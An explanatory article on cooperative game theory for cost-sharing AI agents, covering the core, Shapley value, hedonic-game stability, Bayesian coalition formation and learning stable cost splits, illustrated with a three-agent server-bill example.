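# Coalition formation among learning AI agents that share costs

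## Shared costs, coalitions and what makes them stable

Cooperative game theory studies groups whose members can make binding agreements. One standard application is cost sharing, in which several parties need the same thing, buying it jointly is cheaper than buying it separately, and they must settle who takes part and what each pays. Here the parties are AI agents, software systems that pursue a task with some independence, and they may share a rented server, a dataset or a batch of expert labels. The operator is whoever deploys the agents, sets their task and pays or allocates the bill.

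Learning agents that share costs often have to find out as they go what a joint purchase will cost and what the others can contribute. The classical theory mostly leaves this problem out. In *Lecture notes on Coalitional Games*, a survey for researchers on software agents, Airiau observes that the traditional setting treats the worth of every possible group as common knowledge. That assumption is unrealistic, but it makes it possible to work out exactly which arrangements would last, and knowing those arrangements makes the learning problems easier to state.

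### Three agents and one bill

Agents A, B and C each need computing time. An agent that buys alone pays 6, any two that buy together pay 8 in total, and all three together pay T, which will take several values below. These invented figures fit a server that costs 4 to rent plus 2 for each agent that uses it, which gives 6 for one agent, 8 for two and 10 for three. If T is below 10, the third user brings a volume discount, and if T is above 10, the third user causes congestion or requires extra capacity.

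A coalition is a group of agents that acts jointly and shares one bill; a single agent counts as a coalition of one. The grand coalition contains all the agents. A partition divides the agents into coalitions, with each agent in exactly one. Three agents have five partitions: all together, all apart, and three that pair two agents and leave the third alone.

The cost function c(S) is the lowest cost at which the group S can serve all its members. Here c(S) is 6 for a single agent, 8 for a pair and T for the grand coalition of all three agents. T never exceeds 14, because c(S) is the lowest cost and three agents can always serve themselves as a pair and a single agent for 8 + 6 = 14. *Quantifying Inefficiency of Fair Cost-Sharing Mechanisms for Sharing Economy* (Chau and Elbassioni, 2015) uses a similar convention for travellers who share hotel rooms and taxis, where a group's cost is the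 price of the cheapest room or ride that suits every member.

The saving v(S) is the total that the members of S would pay alone, minus c(S). A single agent saves 0, a pair saves 12 − 8 = 4, and the grand coalition saves 18 − T. Most of the theory is stated in terms of savings, and an agent that pays x saves 6 − x.

### The core

The core is the set of splits of the total bill under which no group pays more than it would by leaving together. In the example, the three payments must add up to T, no agent may pay more than 6, and no two agents may pay more than 8 between them. Since any two agents together pay at most 8, the third must pay at least T − 8. A split of T is therefore in the core exactly when every agent pays between T − 8 and 6.

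Such a split exists exactly when T is at most 12. In any such split, each pair pays at most 8, so the three pairs' payments add up to at most 3 × 8 = 24. Each agent belongs to two pairs, so this sum equals 2T, and T can be at most 12. If T is at most 12, the equal split works, because each agent pays at most 4 and each pair at most 8.

This sum is a special case of the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, which Olga Bondareva published in 1963 and Lloyd Shapley reached independently in *On balanced sets and cores* (Shapley, 1967). Suppose agents can divide their time among several coalitions. Each coalition runs for some fraction of the time, with all its members present, and each agent's fractions add up to one. The core is non-empty if and only if no such schedule costs less than running the grand coalition full time.

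The formal version gives each coalition S in a collection a positive weight λ_S, its fraction of the time. The collection is balanced if, for every agent, the weights of the coalitions that contain it sum to 1. In terms of savings, as *Cores of 3-distant convex games* (2026) restates the theorem, the core is non-empty if and only if

Σ λ_S v(S) ≤ v(N)

for every balanced collection and all its weights, where N is the grand coalition. Substituting the definition of saving turns this into Σ λ_S c(S) ≥ c(N). In the example, the three pairs, each running half the time, form a balanced collection, because each agent spends half its time in each of two pairs. The schedule costs ½ × 8 three times over, which is 12.

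*Combinatorics on Social Configurations* (2024) describes a sharper form of the theorem that requires checking only the minimal balanced collections, those that contain no smaller balanced collection. With three agents, these are the partitions and the collection of three pairs. The partitions require only that T be at most 18 and at most 14, so the three pairs set the tightest limit.

The condition on part-time schedules settles the question about splits because of linear programming duality, which Bondareva used in her proof, according to *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025). Duality pairs every problem of maximising a linear quantity with a problem of minimising another, and the two have the same answer. Here, the first problem is to collect as much money as possible from the agents without giving any group a reason to leave, and the second is to find the cheapest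 part-time schedule. Both answers are 12 in the example. If the actual bill is 12 or less, the agents can cover it with a split that gives no group a reason to leave, and if it is higher, there is a shortfall.

With three agents, there are few enough conditions to check by hand. Twenty agents have more than a million possible coalitions, each with its own condition. Airiau reports that deciding whether a given split is in the core and deciding whether the core is empty are both NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

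### Four values of the joint bill

The Shapley value is one way to split the bill. Suppose the agents arrive one at a time and each pays the amount its arrival adds to the bill. The first pays 6, the second 2 and the last T − 8. An agent's Shapley value is its average payment over all possible orders of arrival. Every agent is first, second and last equally often, so each pays (6 + 2 + T − 8)/3 = T/3. The Shapley value equals the equal split here only because the agents are interchangeable.

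A game is convex if an agent adds at least as much saving to a larger group as to any smaller group inside it. In the example, an agent adds 0 alone, 4 when it joins one other agent and 14 − T when it joins two, so the game is convex only if T is at most 10. *Encouraging the grand coalition in convex cooperative games* (Andreescu and Šunić, 2007) gives tests for three players that confirm this threshold and the one for the core. The tests assume that single agents save nothing and that adding members never reduces the total saving. The core is non-empty if the total saving is at least half the sum of the three pairs' savings (18 − T ≥ 6, or T ≤ 12). The game is convex if the total saving is at least the sum of any two pairs' savings (18 − T ≥ 8, or T ≤ 10).

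| Bill for all three | Total saving | Convex? | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 9 | 9 | yes, strictly | each agent pays between 1 and 6 |
| T = 11 | 7 | no | each agent pays between 3 and 5 |
| T = 12 | 6 | no | only (4, 4, 4) |
| T = 13 | 5 | no | empty |

At T = 9, an agent's added saving rises from 0 to 4 to 5 as the group grows. The core is a hexagon whose corners are the six orderings of (6, 2, 1), which are exactly the payments that arrive-and-pay produces. The agents could therefore charge each newcomer only its added cost, in any order of arrival, and reach a stable split. Shapley (1965) proved in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* that the Shapley value of any convex game is the centre of gravity of the core's corners, which here is (3, 3, 3).

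Core membership doesn't guarantee that every agent gains from cooperating. The split (6, 2, 1) is in the core, yet A gains nothing. Andreescu and Šunić study a stricter property. They say that a splitting rule encourages the grand coalition if no agent would do better in a smaller coalition under the same rule, and they prove that the Shapley value has this property in every convex game. At T = 9, each agent's payment falls from 6 to 4 to 3 as members join, so no existing member has a reason to keep a new one out.

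With a bill of 11, the game is not convex, because the third agent now adds a saving of only 3. Charging in order of arrival gives (6, 2, 3), so the first and last agents together pay 9 for something the two of them could buy for 8. But the game still has a core, a triangle with corners (3, 3, 5), (3, 5, 3) and (5, 3, 3), and the equal split lies in the middle. Convex games always have a core, but a game with a core need not be convex, as *Cores of Cooperative Games in Information Theory* (2009) notes. A proof that a learning method works for convex games therefore doesn't guarantee that it works at T = 11, even though a stable split exists.

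At T = 12, only the equal split of 4 each is stable. If a tenth of C's payment is shifted to A, the split becomes (4.1, 4, 3.9), and A and B together pay 8.1 when they could leave and pay 8. This is a hard case for agents that must estimate costs, because any error in the split gives some pair a reason to leave. The equal split at T = 11 tolerates larger errors. Each pair pays 7⅓, so a pair would gain by leaving only if its two members were overcharged by more than ⅔ in total.

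The Shapley value can fall outside the core even when the core is not empty, which the symmetric example does not show. In a three-agent case from Airiau's notes, A and B save 90 together, A and C save 80, B and C save 70, and all three save 120, while single agents save nothing. The only division of the savings in the core is (50, 40, 30). The Shapley value works out to (45, 40, 35), which gives A and B a total of 85 when they could save 90 without C. An operator who wants payments to reflect average contributions may therefore have to give up some stability.

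When T = 13, no split is stable. The grand coalition is still the cheapest way to serve everyone, since it costs 13, compared with 14 for a pair and a single agent and 18 for three separate purchases. But any split of 13 leaves some pair paying at least 8⅔, and that pair can buy on its own for 8.

Game theorists have proposed several ways to handle games with an empty core. An operator who pays 1 of the bill reduces it to 12 and restores the split (4, 4, 4). Leaving may also carry a cost. Airiau describes the ε-core, in which a group departs only if it gains more than a set amount ε, and in the example a departure cost of ⅔ per group is enough to sustain the equal split. *On the closest balanced game* (2026) finds the game nearest to the actual one that has a core, and uses that core as the solution. If all the savings may be adjusted and are weighted equally, the nearest such game to the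 T = 13 case has bills of 8 2/7 for a pair and 12 3/7 for all three, and the equal split is the only division in its core. The agents still owe 13, so this split leaves 4/7 unpaid.

### When a rule fixes the shares

So far the agents could agree on any split, but in many systems the operator or platform sets the rule, such as equal shares for everyone in a coalition. An agent's payment then depends only on which coalition it is in. This is a hedonic game, in which each agent cares only about who is in its own coalition.

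The name goes back to Greenberg and Dreze (1980), in *Hedonic Coalitions*, who studied people with preferences over both what they consume and which group they belong to. The hedonic game keeps only the preference over groups. Aziz and Savani (2016), in *Hedonic games*, say it can also describe robots and software agents, and *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) applies it to agents built on large language models, the systems behind current chatbots. The paper's reason is that an agent's performance depends on its collaborators and not on how the other coalitions are organised. That is reasonable where coalitions do not compete for the same resource, but if they all want time on one overloaded server, each coalition's use affects the others' bills. Chau and Elbassioni exclude this case by assuming a large pool of replaceable resources, so that a departing group can always buy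 its own.

Different cost-sharing rules produce different hedonic games from the same costs. Suppose one agent would pay 10 alone, another would pay 6, and the two together would pay 12. Under an equal split, each pays 6, so the second agent saves nothing. If they split the cost in proportion to their stand-alone costs, they pay 7.5 and 4.5. Under an egalitarian split, which gives both the same saving, they pay 8 and 4. In the A, B, C example, all three rules give the same result because the agents have the same stand-alone cost.

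Stability now becomes a property of the partition. Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002), in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*, introduced the notions that concern moves by one agent, and Suksompong (2018), in *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games*, sets them beside those for groups:

- A partition is Nash stable if no single agent gains by moving to another coalition or to none. The members of the receiving coalition have no veto.
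- It is individually stable if no single agent can gain by moving into a coalition whose members would all be at least as well off with the newcomer. An agent may always leave to be alone.
- It is core stable if no group of agents can form a new coalition in which every one of them is strictly better off.

Core stability of a partition resembles the core of a cost game, except that under a fixed cost-sharing rule, a departing group must divide its own costs by that same rule and cannot choose its own split.

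Take T = 13 again with equal splits. An agent pays 6 alone, 4 in a pair and 4⅓ in the grand coalition.

| Partition | Payments of A, B, C | Total bill | Nash stable | Individually stable | Core stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C} | 4⅓, 4⅓, 4⅓ | 13 | yes | yes | no |
| {A, B}, {C} | 4, 4, 6 | 14 | no | yes | yes |
| {A}, {B}, {C} | 6, 6, 6 | 18 | no | no | no |

The grand coalition is Nash stable, since an agent that leaves alone raises its cost from 4⅓ to 6. It is not core stable, because two agents that leave together each lower their cost from 4⅓ to 4. The partition {A, B}, {C} is not Nash stable, because C would gain by joining the pair. A and B would each pay ⅓ more if C joined, so C stays outside if they can refuse entry. C also cannot persuade A or B to form a new pair, because either would still pay 4, so this partition is core stable. Suksompong notes that neither Nash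 stability nor core stability implies the other, and in this example no partition has both.

Suksompong proves that both kinds of stable partition exist when payments depend only on coalition size, as they do here. The proof for Nash stability uses a potential function, which assigns each partition a number. When one agent moves, the number changes by exactly that agent's gain. In the example, it is 0 when all agents are apart, 2 for a pair and a single agent, and 3⅔ for the grand coalition. If agents move one at a time and only when they gain, the number rises with every move. Since there are finitely many partitions, the moves must eventually stop. A greedy procedure finds a core stable partition. It forms the coalition that offers its members the best terms, removes them, and repeats with the remaining agents. In the example, this yields a pair and a single agent.

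Without some such structure, these guarantees can fail. Suksompong gives a case with three agents in which one always prefers company and the other two would rather be alone than with it. No partition is Nash stable, because whenever the unwanted agent joins a group, someone leaves. Core stability is easier to guarantee. *Approximately Socially-Optimal Decentralized Coalition Formation with Application to P2P Energy Sharing* (2020) reports that three common rules for sharing costs, the equal, proportional and egalitarian splits, all guarantee a core-stable partition, meaning one that no group has reason to leave. Chau and Elbassioni find that when members pay according to the facilities they use, such a partition exists only in some problems.

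Partitions that are stable under a fixed rule can also cost more than necessary, as with the total bill of 14 in the table. Chau and Elbassioni measure this excess by dividing the cost of the most expensive core stable partition by the lowest possible cost. In the example the ratio is 14/13, so the stable partition costs about 8 per cent more than the minimum. They show that the worst ratio grows only in proportion to the logarithm of K under equal and proportional splits, where K is the maximum number of members in a coalition.

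### Why negotiable shares change the answer

The partition {A, B}, {C} is stable against every group deviation under equal splits, but not if the agents can negotiate their shares. C, which pays 6 alone, can propose buying with A, with A paying 3 and C paying 5. A's payment falls from 4 to 3 and C's from 6 to 5, so both accept, leaving B to pay 6 alone. B can then offer C an equal split of 8, which lowers C's payment from 5 to 4 and B's from 6 to 4. A is now alone, so after two rounds of bargaining the arrangement is the same as at the start, except that A and C have swapped places.

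With T = 13 and free bargaining, no offer ends the cycle, because some group has a reason to move under every partition and every split. Airiau defines a version of the core that covers every partition and allows any division of the savings inside each coalition. To keep all three pairs from leaving, any two agents must together save at least 4, which requires a total saving of at least 6. The grand coalition saves only 5, a pair and a single agent save 4, and three separate agents save nothing.

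Fixed shares can break up a coalition that bargaining could hold together. In Airiau's example, A and B save 90 as a pair, A and C save 80, B and C save 70, and all three together save 120. Negotiating agents can agree to split the 120 as (50, 40, 30) and stay together. If the savings are always divided equally, each agent gets 40 in the grand coalition, so A and B would leave to get 45 each as a pair.

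In a hedonic game, the payoffs are already fixed and only the coalitions remain to be determined, as *Finding Core Members of Cooperative Games using Agent-Based Modeling* (2020) points out. Agents that negotiate have to settle membership and shares together. *On the Nash Stability in the Hedonic Coalition Formation Games* (2014) connects the two settings by examining how an operator should allocate each coalition's value so that a Nash stable partition results. A claim that a coalition is stable therefore means little unless one knows whether its agents can change the shares, and whether they can leave in groups or only one at a time. An operator may not know whether agents can change the shares, because secret side payments let them do so whatever the official rule.

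### What the agents may have to learn

Airiau's list of problems that classical theory did not address includes uncertainty about the value of coalitions and about other agents' competence. Airiau also mentions agents that hold out for more than they currently receive. These obstacles are separate, so information that removes one may not remove the others.

Suppose three agents know that a purchase costs 6 for one agent and 8 for a pair, but all three have never bought together. If the cost for all three, T, could be 11 or 13, they cannot tell whether a stable split exists until they make a joint purchase and learn T. If they had started with the grand coalition instead, they would know T but not whether a pair could do better by leaving. This difficulty comes from bandit feedback, in which an agent or coordinator observes only the result of the coalition that was tried, not of the alternatives.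 When the bill also varies from one purchase to the next, "stable" needs a careful definition, and researchers have defined cores for expected costs and for costs known only to lie within a range.

Uncertainty about a partner's ability affects every coalition that includes that partner, unlike uncertainty about a price that applies to only one group. The bill of 8 for A and B may depend on B preparing the data properly, and it might rise to 11 if B is less capable. If A thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, it expects a bill of 9.5 and a joint saving of 2.5 instead of 4. What A learns about B's ability by working with B also helps it estimate the bills of other coalitions that contain B. B may also know its own ability better than A does, and it has a reason to exaggerate if more capable agents get a larger share.

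Even when agents know every cost and every ability, they can fail to agree because they do not know one another's demands. An agent's aspiration is the saving it currently demands for joining a coalition. Let T be 11, so that the grand coalition saves 7, and let each agent demand 2.5. The three agents then demand 7.5, more than the grand coalition saves, and any two demand 5, more than the 4 a pair saves. No coalition can meet its members' demands, so all three keep paying 6 each, although many ways of dividing the saving are in the core. If C lowers its demand to 2, the demands add up to exactly 7, and the resulting payments of 3.5, 3.5 and 4 are in the core. C had to learn from refusals that it was demanding too much, which more accurate cost data would not have shown.

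## Learning what partners can do

Agents may exaggerate their abilities, so partners who meet repeatedly do better to judge each other by results. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2010), in *Sequentially optimal repeated coalition formation under uncertainty*, work out how an agent should choose partners when each partnership is also a chance to learn. They use a form of Bayesian reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learner improves its choices by trying them and observing the rewards. A Bayesian one also assigns explicit probabilities to what it does not know and revises them as evidence comes in.

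### One round of learning

Each agent has a type, which represents its abilities. An agent knows its own type and assigns a probability to every combination of types the others might have. To keep the problem simple, Chalkiadakis and Boutilier assume that all agents know how likely each outcome is for any given set of types, so the agents only have to learn each other's types.

At the start of a round, each agent works out the value of each coalition it could join. In the paper's example, a good carpenter chooses between two electricians. An ambitious building project earns 1,000 if it succeeds, a moderate one earns 500, and a failed project earns nothing. The table gives the carpenter's beliefs about the more promising electrician's type and the chance of success with each type.

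| Electrician's type | Carpenter's belief | Ambitious project succeeds | Moderate project succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| medium | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| bad | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

By these beliefs, the ambitious project has a 54 per cent chance of success and an expected value of 540. The moderate project has an 83 per cent chance and an expected value of 415. The carpenter therefore values the partnership at 540. In general, agent i values coalition C at

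V_i(C) = max_a Σ_t B_i(t) Σ_s Pr(s | a, t) R(s)

where a is an action open to the coalition, t is a combination of its members' types, B_i(t) is the probability that agent i gives to that combination, s is an outcome and R(s) is its reward. The maximum comes first because the coalition has to pick one action before it knows the types. If the pair could learn the electrician's type beforehand, they would switch to the moderate project whenever the type was bad, and the expected value would rise to 590.

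Next, the agents negotiate who joins each coalition, what it will do and what fraction of the result each member receives. They use fractions because nobody knows the result in advance. Similarly, agents that share a bill can each agree to pay a fixed percentage of the final amount. The agreement has to specify what the coalition will do because members with different beliefs may prefer different projects.

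The coalitions then act, and each agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

new B_i(t) = z · Pr(s | a, t) · B_i(t)

where z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose the ambitious project fails. This happens 90 per cent of the time with a bad electrician and only 20 per cent of the time with a good one. The carpenter's probability that the electrician is good drops from 0.5 to 0.22, and the probability of bad rises from 0.2 to 0.39. With this partner, an ambitious project is now worth about 370 and a moderate one about 391. The carpenter rates the other electrician at 0.3 good, 0.4 medium and 0.3 bad, which makes an ambitious project with that partner worth 430. If both electricians want the same share, a single failure is enough to make the carpenter switch. The failure does not affect the carpenter's beliefs about the other electrician, because agents see only their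 own coalition's results.

### Why a poor-looking partner can be worth trying

Suppose an agent pays 6 a round when it buys alone. If it buys with a particular partner, the two equally split a bill of 8 if the partner is reliable and 14 if not. The agent thinks the partner is reliable with probability 0.3. Its expected share in the first round is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 7 = 6.1, so an agent that considers only the current round buys alone.

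But one round together reveals the partner's type. Over ten rounds, the agent pays 40 in total if the partner is reliable. If the partner is unreliable, the agent pays 7 once and then buys alone, for a total of 7 + 9 × 6 = 61. Its expected total is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 61 = 54.7, compared with 60 if it never tries the partner. On average, the trial costs an extra 0.1 in the first round and saves 0.6 in every later round, so it lowers the expected total even if there are only two rounds. With ten rounds, it does so whenever the chance that the partner is reliable is above 1 in 21.

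This works because the agent can keep a good partner and drop a bad one. If it had to commit to the partner for all ten rounds, it would expect to pay 61, more than it would pay alone.

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier include such future benefits in the value of every agreement. If agent i receives the fraction r_i of the reward, the agreement's long-term value to it is

Q_i = Σ_s Pr(s) [r_i R(s) + γ W_i(B_i^s)]

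where Pr(s) is the probability of outcome s under the agent's current beliefs, B_i^s is its updated beliefs after that outcome, W_i is the value of entering the next round with those beliefs, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts future rewards. The agent cannot assume that it will get the best agreement next time, because others have to accept it. W_i is therefore an average over the agreements that negotiation might produce, weighted by how likely each one is.

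Solving these equations exactly is generally infeasible, so Chalkiadakis and Boutilier propose several approximations. One adds an information bonus to each agreement's immediate value. The bonus is the expected gain from learning the partners' true types, counting only information that would change the agent's choice. In the example, the agent has a 0.3 probability of learning that the partner is reliable, which would save it 2, so the bonus is 0.6. Subtracting the bonus from the expected share of 6.1 gives 5.5, which is below 6, so the agent tries the partner. The bonus is conservative here because it counts the gain from only one future round. Even with ten rounds to go, an agent using this rule would try the partner only if the chance of reliability were above 1 in 5.

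### Stability when agents disagree

Agents that learn from different partnerships will hold different beliefs, and may disagree about what a coalition would cost. Anyone defining a stable agreement then has to decide whose estimates count. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's answer, which they introduced in 2004, is the Bayesian core, the set of agreements that are stable under the agents' own beliefs. An agreement here specifies the partition, the shares and the actions. Two versions matter most:

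- An agreement is in the weak Bayesian core if no group has an alternative under which every member, by its own beliefs, expects to do strictly better.
- It is in the strong Bayesian core if no group has an alternative under which one member expects to do strictly better and believes that no other member would do worse.

Suppose A and B would each pay 6 to buy alone. A expects a joint purchase to cost 11, while B, who doubts A's ability, expects 14. A would therefore agree to pay up to 54.5 per cent of the joint bill and B up to 42.9 per cent. These shares add up to less than the full bill, so buying separately is in the weak Bayesian core. It is not in the strong one, because A believes that an equal split would cost each of them 5.5 and would propose the purchase, although B would refuse.

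Agents who disagree about the joint bill can still reach a deal. If A expected a joint bill of 8, it would agree to pay up to 75 per cent of it. A could then pay 70 per cent and B 30 per cent, and each would expect to gain, even though B believes the joint purchase costs more than buying separately. When all agents hold the same beliefs, the weak Bayesian core is the ordinary core with expected bills in place of known ones.

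Like the ordinary core, the Bayesian core can be empty. When the strong Bayesian core is not empty, agents can reach it by repeatedly making and accepting the offers that look best to them and occasionally experimenting, according to Chalkiadakis and Boutilier. *Coalition Formation under Uncertainty*, by Chalkiadakis, Markakis and Boutilier, relates the Bayesian core to the equilibria of a bargaining game. An agreement in the Bayesian core is stable but not necessarily optimal. Chalkiadakis (2007) used a suboptimal one as a baseline for the simulations in *A Bayesian Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning and Coalition Formation under Uncertainty*.

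In *Bayesian Coalitional Games*, Ieong and Shoham (2008) assume that agents agree on the initial probabilities but then receive different private information. The agents sign a contract that sets their payoffs for each possible state of the world. A contract is in the core if no group would prefer to leave. This must hold before anyone has private information for the ex ante core, once each agent has its own information for the ex interim core, and once everyone knows the true state for the ex post core.

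The three-agent purchase from the first section shows the difference. An agent buying alone pays 6, and a pair pays 8 in total. The bill for all three, T, is equally likely to be 11 or 13, and only A finds out which before the agents commit.

| Payments of A, B, C if T = 11 | Payments if T = 13 | Ex ante core | Ex interim core | Ex post core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3⅔, 3⅔, 3⅔ | 4⅓, 4⅓, 4⅓ | yes | no | no |
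| 5, 3, 3 | 3, 5, 5 | yes | yes | no |

Before anyone knows T, each pair expects to pay 8 under the equal split, so no pair gains by leaving. Once A learns that T is 13, A can offer to leave with B and split the pair's bill equally, at 4 each. B does not know T but can infer from the offer that it is 13, because if T were 11, A would pay only 3⅔ by staying and would not make the offer. Both gain by leaving, since each would pay 4⅓ by staying.

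The second contract prevents this by charging A less when the bill is high. A then has no profitable offer to make to either partner. B and C, who don't know T, still expect to pay a total of 8. When T turns out to be 13, B and C pay 10 but could have paid 8 without A, so the contract is not in the ex post core. No contract is in the ex post core, because no split of 13 is stable.

Fixed percentages like those Chalkiadakis and Boutilier use cannot keep A, B and C together. To stop A from leaving with one of the others when T is 13, B and C would each have to pay at least 5/13 of the bill. They would then expect to pay about 9.2 between them, so they would leave together.

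Ieong and Shoham prove that if agents care only about expected payoffs, every contract in the ex post core is also in the ex interim core, and every contract in the ex interim core is also in the ex ante core. This ordering can fail if agents dislike risk. They also compare the ex interim core with the Bayesian core, which differs mainly in how far agents reason about one another. The ex interim core allows reasoning like B's inference from A's offer, carried to any depth, while the weak Bayesian core allows none. In the strong Bayesian core, an agent considers whether others would gain, but judges this by its own beliefs.

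Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's learning agents also update their beliefs only from results, ignoring what partners reveal during negotiation. In the ten-round example, an unreliable partner that could buy alone for less than 7 would refuse to split a cost of 14 equally. Accepting the split would therefore show, before the first joint purchase, that a partner was reliable.

### Simulations of the learning methods

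Chalkiadakis and Boutilier compared five methods in *Sequential Decision Making in Repeated Coalition Formation under Uncertainty* (2008). The baseline was the myopic method from their 2004 work, in which agents update their beliefs but value each agreement only by its immediate result. The second method was the information bonus. The third, one-step lookahead, considers both the immediate result and an estimate of what the agent's updated beliefs would be worth in the next round. The fourth combines the information bonus with one-step lookahead, and the fifth treats each partner's most probable type as certain.

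In the first setting, ten agents formed companies to bid for large, average or small software projects. Each agent was an interface designer, a programmer or a systems engineer. The agents knew each other's roles but not the quality of each other's work, which had three or four levels depending on the role. Large projects paid off only for coalitions with high total quality and a good mix of roles. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier ran each method 30 times for 500 rounds, with 50 negotiation steps per round.

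Agents that knew all the types from the start earned a discounted total of 258,726 on average. Agents using the information bonus earned 67 per cent of this when they began with uniform beliefs, and 76.6 per cent when they began with a 0.7 probability that each partner's quality differed from its true level. No other method exceeded 51.7 per cent. Agents using the bonus usually achieved these results without becoming much more certain about their partners' types, so they did not need to identify everyone to form profitable coalitions.

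These totals mostly reflect early performance. With the discount factor of 0.985, a reward in round 100 counts about a fifth as much as one in the first round. Lookahead agents had low totals, but near the end of the runs they were earning about as much as the others. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier attribute the low totals to poor predictions of which agreements the next negotiation would produce.

The second setting tested whether agents could apply what they had learned about partners to a new task. Five bandits, each of a different type, spent 400 rounds on two kinds of petty crime that favoured two-member gangs. In the last 100 rounds they could rob a train. If the three right types (the Good, the Bad and the Ugly) formed a gang and chose to rob it, they had an 85 per cent chance of a large reward. The agents did not know which task they would face next.

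| Method | Reward in the last 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| Information bonus | 154,572 |
| Myopic | 66,051 |
| One-step lookahead | 5,651 |
| Bonus combined with lookahead | 3,088 |

Agents that treated the most probable type as certain earned even less. The lookahead methods were at a disadvantage because they planned for a task that was about to change. In a similar setting where agents knew which tasks were coming, both did much better, and the combined method beat the myopic one.

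The results support exploring partners over simply learning from whatever partnerships happen to form, but only when every agent explores. All agents in a run used the same method, so the experiments do not show how an exploring agent fares when others leave it to take the losses from trying new partners.

### Computation, priors and large groups

The number of type combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Even though roles were common knowledge in the software setting, each agent faced between 19,683 and 262,144 possible combinations of quality levels for the other nine. For larger coalitions, the agents worked from a sample of 100 combinations. A run with the information bonus took at most about 700 seconds, while one with lookahead could take more than 25 hours. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier give no bound on how far any of these approximations falls short of optimal play.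 The number of conditions needed to check Ieong and Shoham's cores also grows exponentially with the number of agents.

The agents also depend on their initial beliefs. In the ten-round example, an agent that initially gives the partner less than a 1 in 21 chance of being reliable never tries it, so it never finds out whether it was wrong. The 2008 experiments are only a weak test of this problem because, with three or four quality levels, uniform beliefs already put 67 to 75 per cent of the probability on wrong levels, about as much as the deliberately misinformed beliefs did.

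When there are many agents, there may be no stable split. Jiang, Roozbehani and Dahleh (2017), in *Coalitional game with opinion exchange*, suppose that each agent's estimates are noisy readings of the same true game. The true game and the game each agent believes it is playing are all convex, so each agent on its own would see a stable split. They argue that the Bayesian core is nevertheless empty with probability 1 as the number of agents grows.

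Jiang and colleagues' Bayesian core is stricter than the weak Bayesian core because a split must satisfy every agent's estimates for every group, including groups the agent does not belong to. Suppose A, B and C each pay 6 alone. A thinks any pair would pay 7 and all three would pay 8. B's estimates are 8 and 10, and C's are 8.5 and 11. All three sets of estimates describe convex games. To satisfy A, each pair must pay at most 7, so the three together can pay at most 10.5. That does not cover the 11 that C expects, so the stricter core is empty. An agreement to split the actual bill equally is still in the weak Bayesian core. If a pair left, at least one member would pay half or more of the pair's bill, which each agent expects to be more than a third of the bill for all three.

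The argument is therefore weaker evidence against the original concept than it first appears. The proof is also brief, relies on extreme estimates turning up once there are enough agents, and does not cover games in which the benefit of joining also grows with the number of agents. As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues propose that agents exchange opinions before they divide the savings. If all agents report honestly and converge on a weighted average of their estimates, the averaged game is also convex and has a core. But agents have a reason to exaggerate their own contributions, since their shares depend on the average.

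A more modest goal is a partition in which no agent expects to gain by switching coalitions alone. *Distributed Cooperation Under Uncertainty in Drone-Based Wireless Networks* (Mittal, Maghsudi and Hossain, 2020) pursues this goal for drones that pool power and radio channels to serve ground users. A drone's available power varies over time, and its type is the probability distribution of that power. Each drone estimates a partner's distribution from the data, measures how close the estimate is to each possible type and averages the results, rather than applying Bayes' rule. Drones share information only within their own coalition. They repeatedly choose best replies until they settle on a Nash stable partition. The partition may not be in the Bayesian core, because two or more drones might still expect to gain by leaving together.

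## Finding a stable split from observed costs

The drones in the last example choose their own partners. An operator can instead have one coordinator divide a shared bill so that no group of agents would rather buy on its own. Here the coordinator has to infer each coalition's cost from bills that may vary from one purchase to the next, so it can't check the conditions for the core directly, as it could if it knew the costs.

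### What counts as stable when bills vary

Suppose A, B and C always pay 11 together and an agent alone always pays 6. Each pair's bill is 7 or 9 with equal probability, independent of the other pairs' bills, so it still averages 8.

The expected core is the set of splits of the average total bill under which no group pays more than its own average bill. The equal split is in the expected core because each pair pays 7⅓. The expected core suits agents that must decide whether to stay before they see the prices.

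The robust core is the set of splits that remain stable once the actual costs are known. *Probabilistically robust stabilizing allocations in uncertain coalitional games* (Pantazis, Fabiani and colleagues, 2022) defines it strictly, so that no group may pay more than the lowest bill it could get. In the example, each pair could pay at most 7, which limits the three agents' total to 10.5. They owe 11, so the robust core is empty. A looser definition tolerates a small probability of instability, but even the best splits here, such as (3, 4, 4), are stable only half the time. The equal split is stable only if all three pairs' bills come out at 9, which happens one time in eight.

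A coalition has a reason to leave if its share of the costs is more than what it would pay on its own. A split is PAC stable if this is unlikely for a coalition drawn at random from some distribution, which might describe the coalitions that have formed in the past. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard machine learning framework for results that are very likely to be right in most cases.

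The expected core settles only what each agent pays on average, so someone still has to cover the difference when the total bill is unusually high. *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (Grabisch and Lorenzini, 2026) reviews several proposals. In Granot's, agents agree on payments in advance and then scale them in proportion to the actual bill, which is equivalent to agreeing on fixed percentages. Suijs and colleagues set each agent's share of the average bill separately from its share of any deviation, so an agent that dislikes risk can take on less of it.

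### How many bills a coordinator needs

With full-information feedback, the coordinator learns in every round what each coalition would have paid, perhaps from a supplier's price list. With bandit feedback, it sees only the bill of the coalition it tries.

Pantazis, Franci and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally robust stability of payoff allocations in stochastic coalitional games*, use samples for each coalition to construct a set of probability distributions close to the observed data. They then look for a split that is stable on average under every distribution in these sets. They prove that such a split is also stable under the true distribution, with a guarantee that holds for finite samples. As the samples accumulate, the set of these splits converges to the expected core.

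*Learning the Expected Core of Strictly Convex Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Tran, Ta and colleagues, 2024) points out that a simpler version works when the costs have known limits. The coordinator averages each coalition's bills, subtracts a margin of error e from each average, and looks for a split under which no coalition pays more than its reduced average. If every average is within e of the true expected cost, any split the coordinator finds is in the expected core.

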